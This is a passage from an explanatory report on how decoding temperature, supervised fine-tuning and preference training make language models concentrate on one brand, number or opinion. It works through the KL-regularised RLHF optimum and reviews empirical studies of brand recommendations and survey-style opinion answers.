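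Anthropic now recommends that developers who used a low temperature to get consistent answers change the prompt instead. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends adjusting the amount of reasoning or prescribing a structured format. A format that allows only one spelling of each brand would prevent divided wordings, but it would not make the model choose the brands more evenly.

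Services that silently ignore the temperature setting can also mislead researchers. OpenRouter resells access to many models, and its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that the service ignores any temperature sent to Claude Opus 4.7. Someone who requests temperature 0 gets text generated at the default setting, with no error message. A researcher who compared temperature 0 with temperature 1 through such a service would find no difference, and could wrongly conclude that temperature has no effect on the model's lean.

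### Why temperature 0 does not always give the same answer

Even where customers can set a temperature of 0, the same prompt can produce different text. Anthropic notes that the setting never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A service processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the group can change the order of the additions. In the paper's example, "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499 as the next word of a recipe. A tiny rounding difference reverses their ranking, so greedy decoding picks "butter" instead, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

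Rounding alone would hardly ever make the model choose brand B when it trails 60 to 40, because the gap in log-odds between the brands is about 200 times as large as the gap between eggs and butter. But a long answer or stretch of reasoning contains many close choices, and a swap at any of them could lead to a different brand. Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which accuracy on the same questions changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

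This variation does not restore the model's original probabilities. Whether rounding tips a close choice depends on the hardware and on other customers' requests, so a model with a 51 percent lean might name A in every answer one day and in most answers another. Engineers can remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions, but this slows the model somewhat.

### Text that developers generate for training

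A low temperature has wider effects when developers generate text to train another model, because one setting can shape a whole dataset. The service guides don't include the temperatures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to generate their own training text, and the limits on customers may not apply inside the companies. Outside developers must use the default temperature if they generate a dataset with Claude Opus 5, but they can choose any temperature if they run an open model.

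That developer also has reason to choose different temperatures for different tasks, because temperature affects quality. Song and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5 percent of a set of programming problems under greedy decoding, but only 31.8 percent on average at temperature 1. On AlpacaEval, which consists largely of simpler, open-ended requests, sampling scored slightly higher than greedy decoding, at 29.2 against 26.8. For GPT-4-Turbo, a stronger model, the difference on the programming problems was much smaller, with 89.6 percent solved under greedy decoding and 84.1 percent with sampling. So a developer has more reason to use a low temperature for code than for recommendations and essays, where a lean towards a brand or an opinion is more likely to show up.

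A dataset can also combine text from several decoding settings. If half of the answers to the shoe question come from greedy decoding and half from sampling at temperature 1, 80 percent of all the answers name A. A model with an 80 percent lean at temperature 1 would also produce that share, as would one with a 60 percent lean at a temperature of about 0.29. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the share of A alone, so anyone who wants to know how much decoding contributed needs a record of the settings or access to the model.

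## How does preference training sharpen a lean before any text is decoded?

Preference training may increase a model's lean toward one answer before any text is decoded, so the lean can be exaggerated even when the temperature is fixed at 1. In theory, if a model gives an answer 60 percent of the time and raters favor that answer by 55 to 45, training can raise its share to 92 percent. If the raters are evenly split, it stays at 60 percent. Experiments show that tuned models concentrate on one answer far more than their base models do, though part of that change appears with instruction tuning, before preference training begins.

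### What preference training maximises

In RLHF, the reward r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y. A model trained for reward alone can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model from which preference training starts. The training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the model being trained, π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

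With two brands, basic calculus gives the best balance. Let p be the reference model's probability for brand A and q the trained model's. The quantity to maximise is then

q × r(A) + (1−q) × r(B) − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))]

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives

ln(q/(1−q)) = ln(p/(1−p)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

So preference training adds the difference in reward, divided by β, to the log-odds of A. This can create a lean where there was none, whereas a low temperature multiplies the log-odds and so does not change an exact tie.

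For any number of answers, the same calculation gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this is the only optimum for any β above zero. He also shows that maximising the objective amounts to bringing the model as close as possible to this distribution, as measured by KL divergence. DPO has the same optimum.

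The formula applies to whole answers, so if every wording that recommends B earns the same reward, training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. B's total then changes just as it would with a single wording, whereas a low temperature would put an option with several wordings at a disadvantage.

### How a narrow majority of raters becomes near-unanimity

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers A to B as e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If a share s of raters prefers A, the best-fitting rewards differ by ln(s/(1−s)), which is the log-odds of the raters' support. Putting this into the optimum gives

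log-odds of A after training = log-odds of A before training + (log-odds of rater support)/β

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) states the same result as π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × s^(1/β), where ∝ means "is proportional to" and s is the raters' support for answer y. The paper reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises s to between the 10th and the 100th power. In its example, 80 percent of raters prefer one of two answers and β is 0.1. If the reference model favors neither answer, the trained model writes the preferred one 99.9999 percent of the time.

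Real disagreements over shoes or policies are often closer than that. In the running example, suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 60 percent, 55 percent of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1. The odds on A start at 1.5. Training multiplies them by the raters' odds, 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β = 10, which is about 7.4. The odds after training are therefore about 11.2, a probability of 92 percent. A temperature of 0.7 then raises this to 97 percent. Without preference training, the same temperature would have given 64 percent.

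Training stops at 92 percent because of the penalty. Moving from 60 to 92 percent raises the average reward by 0.064 and adds a penalty of 0.026, for a net gain of 0.038. Moving from 60 to 100 percent would raise the reward by 0.080 but add a penalty of 0.051, for a smaller net gain of 0.029.

The table gives the trained model's probability for A, in percent, when the reference model starts at 60.

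| Raters who prefer A (percent) | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 17 | under 0.01 |
| 49 | 59 | 50 | 3 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 51 | 61 | 69 | 99 |
| 55 | 65 | 92 | over 99.99 |
| 80 | 86 | over 99.99 | over 99.99 |

If raters split evenly, A and B earn the same reward and the 60 percent lean towards A stays the same, however small β is. The theorem therefore describes how training amplifies a majority among raters, and the model's own lean is only the starting point. At a β of 0.1, a rater majority of 51 to 49 for B cancels the lean towards A, and a majority of 55 to 45 reverses it.

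Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers, provided the same kind of formula describes the raters' choices. In their example, 55 percent of survey respondents choose a higher minimum wage as the best way to reduce income inequality, and the other three options get 20, 15 and 10 percent. With a β of 0.1 and no initial lean, the trained model would choose the minimum wage more than 99.99 percent of the time.

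A real model's figures may differ from these because training usually ends before the model reaches the optimum. Raters also compare whole answers, which differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as brand, while the 55 percent in the example refers only to the effect of the brand. If most raters choose based on clarity, the brand may barely affect the reward.

A limited number of comparisons can also produce a majority by chance. If raters are evenly split and developers collect 100 comparisons of A and B, at least 55 will favour A about 18 percent of the time. If the reward model fitted a 55 to 45 split exactly, training would produce a 92 percent lean towards A. The reverse split is equally likely and would leave A with 17 percent. Reward models learn from many related comparisons at once, which reduces the error, but a small β magnifies the error that remains.

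Amplifying a majority is sometimes useful. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic that Slocum and colleagues use, raters disagree 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. A model that follows the majority filters out such errors, as majority voting does in arithmetic. But the reward alone does not distinguish a rater's mistake from a difference in taste. Slocum and colleagues propose a modified objective, soft preference learning, that controls how varied the answers are separately from how closely the model follows the reference model.

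### Raters who favour familiar text

The theorem assumes that most raters prefer the same answer. The typicality bias identified by Zhang and colleagues would produce such a majority even when two answers are equally good, and it would usually favour the answer that was already more probable under the model. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things more after repeated exposure and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

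Their measure of familiarity is the logarithm of the probability that a base model gives to the answer. They write the reward as

r(y) = true usefulness of y + α × ln π_ref(y)

plus a noise term that does not depend on the answer. A positive α means that raters reward familiar text beyond its usefulness. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness/β)

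Among equally useful answers, the last factor cancels out, leaving the reference probabilities raised to a power above 1. A temperature below 1 does the same to token probabilities, but preference training builds the sharpening into the model, so it remains even at temperature 1.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more probable answer also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using the GLM 4.5 base model. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. But equally correct answers aren't necessarily equally useful, and familiar wording may sometimes help because it is clearer.

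Taken at face value, an α of 0.57 means that raters choosing between two equally good one-word answers, with reference probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, prefer the more likely one 56 percent of the time. This bias would therefore produce about the same majority as in the running example. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, equivalent to a temperature of 0.15, and the lean rises from 60 to 94 percent. With a β of 1, it would rise only to 65 percent, so the bias has a large effect only when the penalty is weak.

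That calculation probably overstates the effect on ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token. In a 100-token answer, a brand name changes that average by only a hundredth as much as it changes the total. If raters respond to the average, the same α would raise a 60 percent lean to just 61 percent. The estimate is good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but a poor basis for predicting a particular brand's share.

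The exponent in this formula also applies to complete answers, so typicality bias can work against an option that can be worded in many ways. In the earlier example with ten equally likely reasons, each of the ten texts is less familiar than the single stock sentence recommending the rival.

### Small differences in reward, and none at all

Textbooks often attribute mode collapse, in which a trained model concentrates on one or a few of many acceptable outputs, to the direction of the KL divergence. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared, and it is called reverse KL when the trained model comes first, as in the objective above. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reverse KL counts only the regions where the model places probability, so a model can settle on one likely region of the target and ignore the others. Forward KL,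 which uses the opposite order, tends to make the model cover them all.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this intuition is a poor guide to training with rewards. They contend that the optimal distribution is usually concentrated on one kind of answer, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose diversity. The shape of that distribution depends mainly on β and on how differences in reward compare with the reference probabilities. They find that replacing reverse KL with forward KL does not solve the problem.

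Preference training multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by e^(reward difference/β), where β is the strength of regularisation. GX-Chen and colleagues mention a β of 0.001 as an example of weak regularisation. If A's reward is 0.01 higher than B's, training at that β multiplies the odds on A by e^10, about 22,000, and a 60 percent lean becomes 99.997 percent. A reward model could easily produce a difference that small for reasons unrelated to quality.

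Preference training sharpens a lean only when the two answers earn different rewards. If the rewards are equal, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, so a 60 percent preference for one of the two shoe brands stays at 60 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a cause of poor diversity too, because a good answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare no matter how far developers lower β.

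*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but draws the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can write keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but brand B's could still fall to one in a million, and readers would then almost never see it. The disagreement is over whether collapse means that an answer becomes impossible or only very rare.

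Dymetman examines rewards of 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with the unacceptable answers removed and the rest rescaled. If both brands are acceptable, they keep their 60 to 40 ratio. In practice, models trained with such rewards still lose diversity. Dymetman explains that a network usually cannot reproduce the optimal distribution exactly, so training produces one of the possible approximations instead.

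Dymetman illustrates the choice with five possible answers, three of them acceptable. In the ideal distribution, these three get 20, 44 and 36 percent of the probability. One substitute nearly keeps those proportions but gives 7 percent to unacceptable answers. Another gives unacceptable answers only 2 percent but puts 88 percent on a single acceptable answer. For a small enough β, the objective scores the lopsided substitute higher, because the gain in acceptable answers outweighs the loss of variety. With Dymetman's figures, this happens once β falls below about 0.064, well within the range that Slocum and colleagues call typical. A network could likewise learn to name one brand reliably because that is the easiest way to avoid bad answers, even though nobody rewarded the brand. Dymetman's argument is theoretical and supported by small constructed examples.

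### Drift among equally correct answers

Some developers drop the KL penalty when they train on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The usual method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. For each problem, the software samples a group of answers and marks each one correct or incorrect. It then raises the probability of answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

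All correct answers in a group receive the same credit, so the objective gives a model that always writes one correct solution the same score as a model that spreads its answers over ten. Which of them emerges depends on the course of training. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that the course favours concentration. A solution that the model already prefers appears more often in each group, so it collects more of the upward adjustments. For two correct solutions with probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each step is

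η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the size of the learning step and A⁺ is the credit for a correct answer. If both shoe brands counted as correct, the gap π₁ − π₂ would start at 0.2. By the time A had reached 90 percent the gap would be 0.8, and the drift towards A would be four times as fast. An answer that falls far below a probability of 1/K then disappears from most groups. With groups of eight, an answer at 1 percent turns up in only about 8 percent of them, and training cannot reinforce an answer that the model did not sample.

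Lochab and colleagues tested this with a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct, so that they could track every probability throughout training. Probability concentrated on whichever correct output started out most likely. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in the early samples determined which correct one came to dominate. A 60 percent lean would therefore tend to grow under this method even with equal rewards, whereas at the optimum with a KL penalty it would stay at 60 percent.

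Lochab and colleagues set β to zero throughout, so their theorem does not cover training that keeps the penalty. GRPO also stops updating the model on a problem when every answer in the group is correct, since no answer then beats the average, so a question on which either brand is always acceptable would produce no drift. The drift needs some failures alongside the two good answers, which is normal in mathematics but less so in shoe recommendations. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar concentration in several other fields where reinforcement learning could reach different outcomes with nearly equal rewards.

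### Random numbers, coins and opinions

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) report the most extensive measurements in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature 1, where decoding adds no sharpening, with 200 separate requests per test. Asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78 percent of cases and used only 15 of the 100 numbers. From 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97 percent of cases, compared with the 70 percent for a random digit in Vo and colleagues' study. Asked to flip a coin, it answered heads 85 percent of the time. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52 percent of cases, so the concentration does not depend on one famous number.

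They also told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30, and it answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The model evidently used the instruction only to find the likelier option. When A was assigned 70 percent, its log-odds were about 14.75, which corresponds to one B in roughly 2.5 million answers. Temperature divides the log-odds, so lowering A's share to 70 percent would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's service allowed at most 2. The same model accurately stated the requested proportions when asked for them in a single answer. Prompting methods such as verbalized sampling make use of this ability.

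GPT-4o's base model is not public, so these results cannot show what tuning changed. Jang and colleagues therefore compared the base and tuned versions of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each version to follow five stated distributions: a fair coin, a 70 to 30 split, and three different spreads over five options. They measured the mismatch by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the requested and actual shares. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap.

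| Model | Tuning, as Jang and colleagues describe it | Average distance, base version | Average distance, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | includes RLHF | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | supervised fine-tuning only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | several stages, including DPO | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The coin is the closest parallel to a slight lean between two brands. One side came up about 61 percent of the time in Mistral's base version, a distance of 0.11 from an even split, and 84 percent of the time in the tuned version. For Llama the figure rose from 55 to 91 percent, and Qwen's tuned version gave the same side every time. On the 70 to 30 split, however, tuning brought Llama closer to the target proportions, reducing its distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

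The comparison is flawed because the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the tuned models' prompts included none. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the prompt the same. They calculated the difference between a base model's parameters and its tuned successor's, then added varying amounts of that difference to the base model. For Qwen, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125 percent of it. Over the same range, the average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 59 to 95 percent. The change in parameters must therefore account for much of the concentration.

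Additional training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder is the same base model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text, and its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the original's 0.203.

Jang and colleagues measured the average distance at each stage of OLMo-2's training. It rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each stage built on the one before, so we cannot infer from these figures how DPO would have affected a model without supervised fine-tuning.

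Jang and colleagues also tested opinions, because political questions, unlike coin tosses, have no correct distribution of answers. They gave GPT-4o short descriptions of people's race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had it answer Pew Research Center survey questions as each person would. For each of 100 pairs of a person and a question, they repeated the request 50 times at temperature 1. In 57 pairs the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and in 80 pairs one answer made up more than 90 percent of the responses. A model that chose one answer 60 percent of the time would give 50 identical answers less than once in a hundred billion attempts. To have a 50 percent chance of doing so, it would need to choose that answer with a probability of about 98.6 percent.

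Some of that consistency may be appropriate, since a strong supporter of one party will answer certain questions predictably. But real people who share all six characteristics still disagree, and the model's combined answers for 100 such people were an average distance of 0.46 from the actual survey results. Replacing the people with others matched to the respondents for each question made no significant difference. Jang and colleagues also had no base version of GPT-4o to compare, so the opinion results show that a finished assistant's answers are nearly fixed, but not which stage of training is responsible.

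Later models vary widely. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, only 11 percent of the time and used 59 different numbers. When asked for a 70 to 30 split, GPT-5.4 gave the likelier option 77 percent of the time in one run, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it every time. The companies do not publish enough about their training to explain the difference, but GPT-5.4's results suggest that a commercial assistant can avoid collapsing as far as GPT-4o did.

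### How much of the collapse comes from preference training?

Mistral is hard to reconcile with the claim that preference training causes the sharpening. According to public descriptions, its tuned version had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, yet its average distance grew by 0.26, more than the 0.15 for Llama, which did have RLHF. In OLMo-2, about two-fifths of the increase appeared before DPO began. Raters' majorities and the exponent 1/β cannot explain either result.

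Supervised fine-tuning, like pretraining, fits the model's probabilities to frequencies in text, so it has no built-in tendency to exaggerate. The sharpening must come from the examples or from how the model fits them. A tuning set normally has one answer per request, often in a uniform style, and a model that fits a small set too closely can become almost certain of answers it saw once. Zhang and colleagues cite such overfitting and the rigid templates of chat training as earlier explanations for the loss of diversity. Examples written by another tuned model may also carry over its sharpened choices.

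Preference training still adds to the effect. In OLMo-2, DPO produced the largest single increase, though only by a small margin. Slocum and colleagues isolated the effect more directly by applying DPO to a version of Mistral-7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, TruthfulQA and MMLU, the model grew overconfident, so its probabilities became a less reliable guide to its accuracy. These questions have correct answers, so the test shows overconfidence but does not measure a lean between equally good options.

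Tuning as a whole therefore sharpens a model's probabilities, and preference training is one contributor, which is a broader claim than the original argument made. These experiments did not test the predicted size of that contribution, because Jang and colleagues measured probabilities before and after tuning but not how raters had split on the answers. Checking whether 55 percent support turns a 60 percent lean into a 92 percent one would require both.

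## What do measurements of brand and opinion answers show?

When researchers ask a model the same short question about brands many times, its answers are often far more one-sided than a 60 percent lean would produce, even at temperature 1. Its favourite also changes easily with the wording of the question or a small difference between the products. Opinion studies find that training a model towards one side of a disagreement can make it favour that side almost everywhere and make it less able to give the other side's answer on request. Most of the brand studies count sampled answers at a single temperature, so they are better at measuring how one-sided the answers are than at explaining why.

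### Naming a brand and choosing one

Parikh asked 102 models his one-name questions in 42 product categories, from soda to cloud providers, at temperature 1. In each category, he found the model's most common answer to a prompt like "Name a running shoe brand" and counted how often the model gave that same brand in reply to other questions. In the last version, he asked for a recommendation and then asked "Which one would you pick?" in the same conversation, four times per model and category.

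| Question | Categories, out of 42, in which the models' most common brand changed | Answers that match the model's own named brand (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 89 |
| Choose | 6 | 73 |
| Recommend | 16 | 57 |
| Recommend, then pick | 26 | 31 |

The 89 percent in the first row is too high for slight leans. If a model leaned 60 to 40 between two brands, its most common answer in a batch of eight would make up about 66 percent of the batch on average. This is above 60 percent because the most common answer is whichever brand comes out ahead in that batch. An average of 89 percent means that most models lean much more strongly than this on most of these questions. Decoding cannot be the cause, because the answers were sampled at temperature 1.

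Although the models picked the brand they had named only 31 percent of the time (last row), they still included it in their recommendations 83 percent of the time. It came first in 60 percent of the lists that included it, but the models picked it from only 37 percent of those lists, compared with about 30 percent for a random draw. The models also tended to agree on their new picks, switching from Delta to Singapore Airlines, from Chrome to Firefox and from Google to DuckDuckGo. An audit based on naming a brand and one based on picking from a list would therefore reach opposite conclusions about Delta, even with the same models in the same fortnight.

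Each company's models tended to favour its own AI assistant, but not its other products. Anthropic's models, for example, recommended Claude in 92 percent of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models did so in 15 percent. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other companies' models did.

Parikh also checked whether web search would change the picks. Claude Opus 5.5 could search when answering the two-part question in all 42 categories but never did. It moved away from the commonly named brand in 25 of the 26 categories where the other models did. This was a spot check of one model, but it suggests that web pages will often have no influence on answers to short questions, because the model does not search for them.

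### The same choice at each stage of training

Parikh measured probabilities in three open models instead of sampling replies. At each training stage, he gave the model a list of three brands, started its reply with "I'd pick", and recorded the probability of each name, with the list in both orders. The table shows the probability of the brand that the 102 models usually picked, divided by the combined probability of that brand and the brand they usually named. The figures are averages over the 26 categories where the two brands differ.

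| Model | Base (percent) | After supervised fine-tuning (percent) | Change during DPO (points) | 90 percent interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58 | 52 | +24 | 16 to 33 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54 | 58 | +11 | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63 | 57 | +16 | 7 to 25 |

Preference training enlarged all three of these slight leans, which are the kind the original argument describes. For OLMo 3 7B, the average share rose from 52 to about 76 percent. If that average came from a single pair of brands and β were 0.1, then under the formula for preference training, this increase would result from only 53 percent of judges preferring the picked brand.

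However, the judges hardly ever compared these brands. Parikh searched OLMo 3's 260,000 preference pairs for advice requests in the 26 categories. The preferred answer led with the picked brand three times, and the rejected answer did so once. A majority of judges favouring Brooks or Firefox therefore cannot directly explain the change. Training must have rewarded some more general quality that also affects the choice of brand. The effect extends beyond brands. When Parikh asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5 percent in the base model, 27 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after DPO.

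Parikh's suspicion about judge models has some support. He looked at categories where Tulu 3's base model favoured a different brand from GPT-4o, the judge for Tulu 3. DPO moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 14. He had to use the current GPT-4o instead of the older version that did the rating.

The results fit less well with typicality bias, the tendency of raters to reward familiar text. That bias should raise the brands a base model already favours most. In all three models, DPO tended to raise the brands the base model favoured less, although the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23. Preference training appears to have shifted these models towards different brands rather than only strengthening their existing preferences.

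All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their recipe, so their results are not independent. The two ways of measuring also gave different results for OLMo 3 7B. Its probabilities changed during DPO, but its sampled picks changed only during the reinforcement learning that followed.

### Identical products and small differences

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, used invented brands to isolate the effect of a brand's name. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had made-up names that the models did not recognise. They used English and Chinese prompts at a temperature of 0.7, repeated each combination 20 to 30 times, and counted recommendations in the text.

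When all ten products had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description, the real brand won all 670 valid trials. The temperature contributed little to this result. At a temperature of 0.7, a brand with 60 percent of the probability and nine equally likely rivals would win only about 82 percent of trials. If the real brand had the same probability in every trial and a single token decided the choice, 670 straight wins imply that its probability was at least about 96 percent before the temperature sharpened the distribution.

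But the real brand won only 1.7 to 4.6 percent of direct comparisons when the invented brand had clearly better details. Chu and Hou then varied the size of the advantage. The invented brand won about 4 to 6 percent of comparisons when the details were equal. The smallest advantage they tested raised that to 64 to 80 percent, depending on whether the advantage was in rating, price, reviews or ingredients. They estimate that the invented brand would win half the time with an extra 0.075 stars or a 7.3 percent discount.

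The results behind those averages differed widely between models. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage, it won 92 percent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, 83 percent by Gemini and 22 percent by Claude. A smaller experiment with USB-C cables and AA batteries, using Anker and Duracell as the real brands, found a similar overall pattern.

The wording of a product description could have the same effect as a better rating. The invented brand won 73 percent of comparisons between otherwise identical products when its description included a made-up claim of clinical evidence. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the claims no longer distinguished one product from another, and the real brand won 94 percent of the time.

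The 96 percent probability describes one context, in which only the name differed, so it does not show how much it takes to change the answer. A shopper's prompt, or a web page the model retrieves, usually contains prices and ratings, and with that information the same model may have no noticeable lean towards the famous name.

### Lists with room for five brands

Malthouse and colleagues asked six models to name up to five brands of their own choosing in each of five categories. They asked each model about each category 40 times, for a total of 1,200 lists. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with web search turned off. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't accept a custom temperature, so at least that model ran at its default.

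The list of competing brands came from market data, so it also included brands that the models never named. For cordless drills, DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi all scored 100 percent, meaning that every answer included them. Craftsman and Black+Decker appeared in none. Each answer had room for only five names, so six models from three companies must have given nearly the same five brands 240 times, with only the order changing. The scores may not be exact, because five cruise lines also scored 100 percent even though a sixth, Disney, occasionally appeared.

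The order of the brands still carried information, which the researchers measured with the mean reciprocal rank. A brand gets 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and 0 if it is missing, and its score is the average over all lists. DeWalt scored clearly higher than Bosch and Ryobi. Premium brands such as DeWalt and Patagonia scored highest in drills and hiking jackets. This resembles the specialist taste that Parikh found, but the pattern did not hold in every category.

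Models could recommend brands that they had left out when given plain prompts. Malthouse and colleagues wrote 20 requests for drills that described a buyer's needs, for example a weekend builder who learns from online tutorials, and ran each twice on all six models. Craftsman rose from 0 to 35 percent of lists. Similar requests for hiking jackets raised L.L.Bean from 0 to only 5 percent. When the prompts borrowed phrases from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman reached 81 percent and L.L.Bean 89 percent. The researchers chose these two brands because the models had omitted them in response to the plain prompts, so the results illustrate what a prompt can do rather than its typical effect.

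### How much of the variation is due to the brand?

Some studies summarise such results as the share of the variance, or total variation in answers, that goes with each factor. Żatuchin (2026), *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, covers 12,933 responses about 20 brands, in eight languages, from three providers' models. The language of the question accounted for 26.5 percent of the variance and the brand for 1.5 percent.

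Language accounted for eighteen times as much of the variance in the tone of responses as brand did, but tone does not measure which brand a model recommends. A separate program scored the tone, and it rated 36 percent of the English answers as negative, compared with under 1 percent of those in the other seven languages. The program was trained on tweets, and English was the only one of the eight languages in its documented sentiment training. The gap may therefore come from the scoring program rather than the answers. Without the English responses, language accounted for 5.1 percent of the variance and brand for 2.2 percent. These figures also do not measure how much the answers vary when someone asks the same question again.

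How much variance a factor explains also depends on what the researchers chose to vary. Chu and Hou found that brand explained 1.2 percent of the variation in rankings over 14,395 trials, while ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 percent and position in the list explained 6.5 percent. Quality differed widely in these trials, so brand could make little difference to the rankings. When quality was held equal in the same project, brand determined the result of every trial.

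### What changes with the temperature

Only a few studies have varied the temperature while keeping the prompts fixed. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* did so with the airport prompts mentioned earlier. In each request, its models listed destinations chosen from 300 American airports and gave a probability for each, instead of naming a single destination. The sweep took 600 requests, with ten repeats at each of ten temperatures in each of the six settings.

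The written probabilities changed little with temperature. The likeliest destination averaged 17.6 percent at a temperature of 0.1 and 14.9 percent at 1, and the combined share of the top five fell from 57 to 49 percent as the temperature rose. Temperature would have a much larger effect on a model that named one airport per request. If one airport had a probability of 15 percent at temperature 1 and no other had more than 10 percent, the model would name that airport at least 87 percent of the time at 0.1.

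Greedy decoding made little difference either. Over 20 repeats of the prompt for Indianapolis, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B listed 32 different destinations at a temperature of 0.2 and 27 with greedy decoding, at a temperature of 0. Temperature acts on the digits as the model writes them, and the most likely list still describes a spread of destinations, so greedy decoding reproduces that spread. The study tests only the stability of the probabilities a model writes down, which differ from the probabilities it assigns to answers. The choice of model had a larger effect than the temperature. Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters agreed on the most likely destination for only 30 percent of the 20 traveller profiles.

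As expected, low temperatures amplified a brand preference in an experiment on nappies. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, Sun and Zhang (2025) asked GPT-4o to imagine visiting a store and buying Pampers, Huggies or neither at stated prices. With Pampers at 31 cents and Huggies at 30, they ran the prompt 1,000 times at each of several temperatures. At temperatures below 1, GPT-4o chose Pampers, the leading brand, more often than its probability implied. Above 1, the shares became more even, and beyond 1.8 the output was nonsense.

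### Opinions

Research on opinions began by comparing models with the public. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, found that the spread of models' opinions differed substantially from that of American demographic groups, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. The gap remained when prompts steered the models towards a particular group. GPT-4o's nearly fixed answers to Pew questions, described above, are a later example of the same problem.

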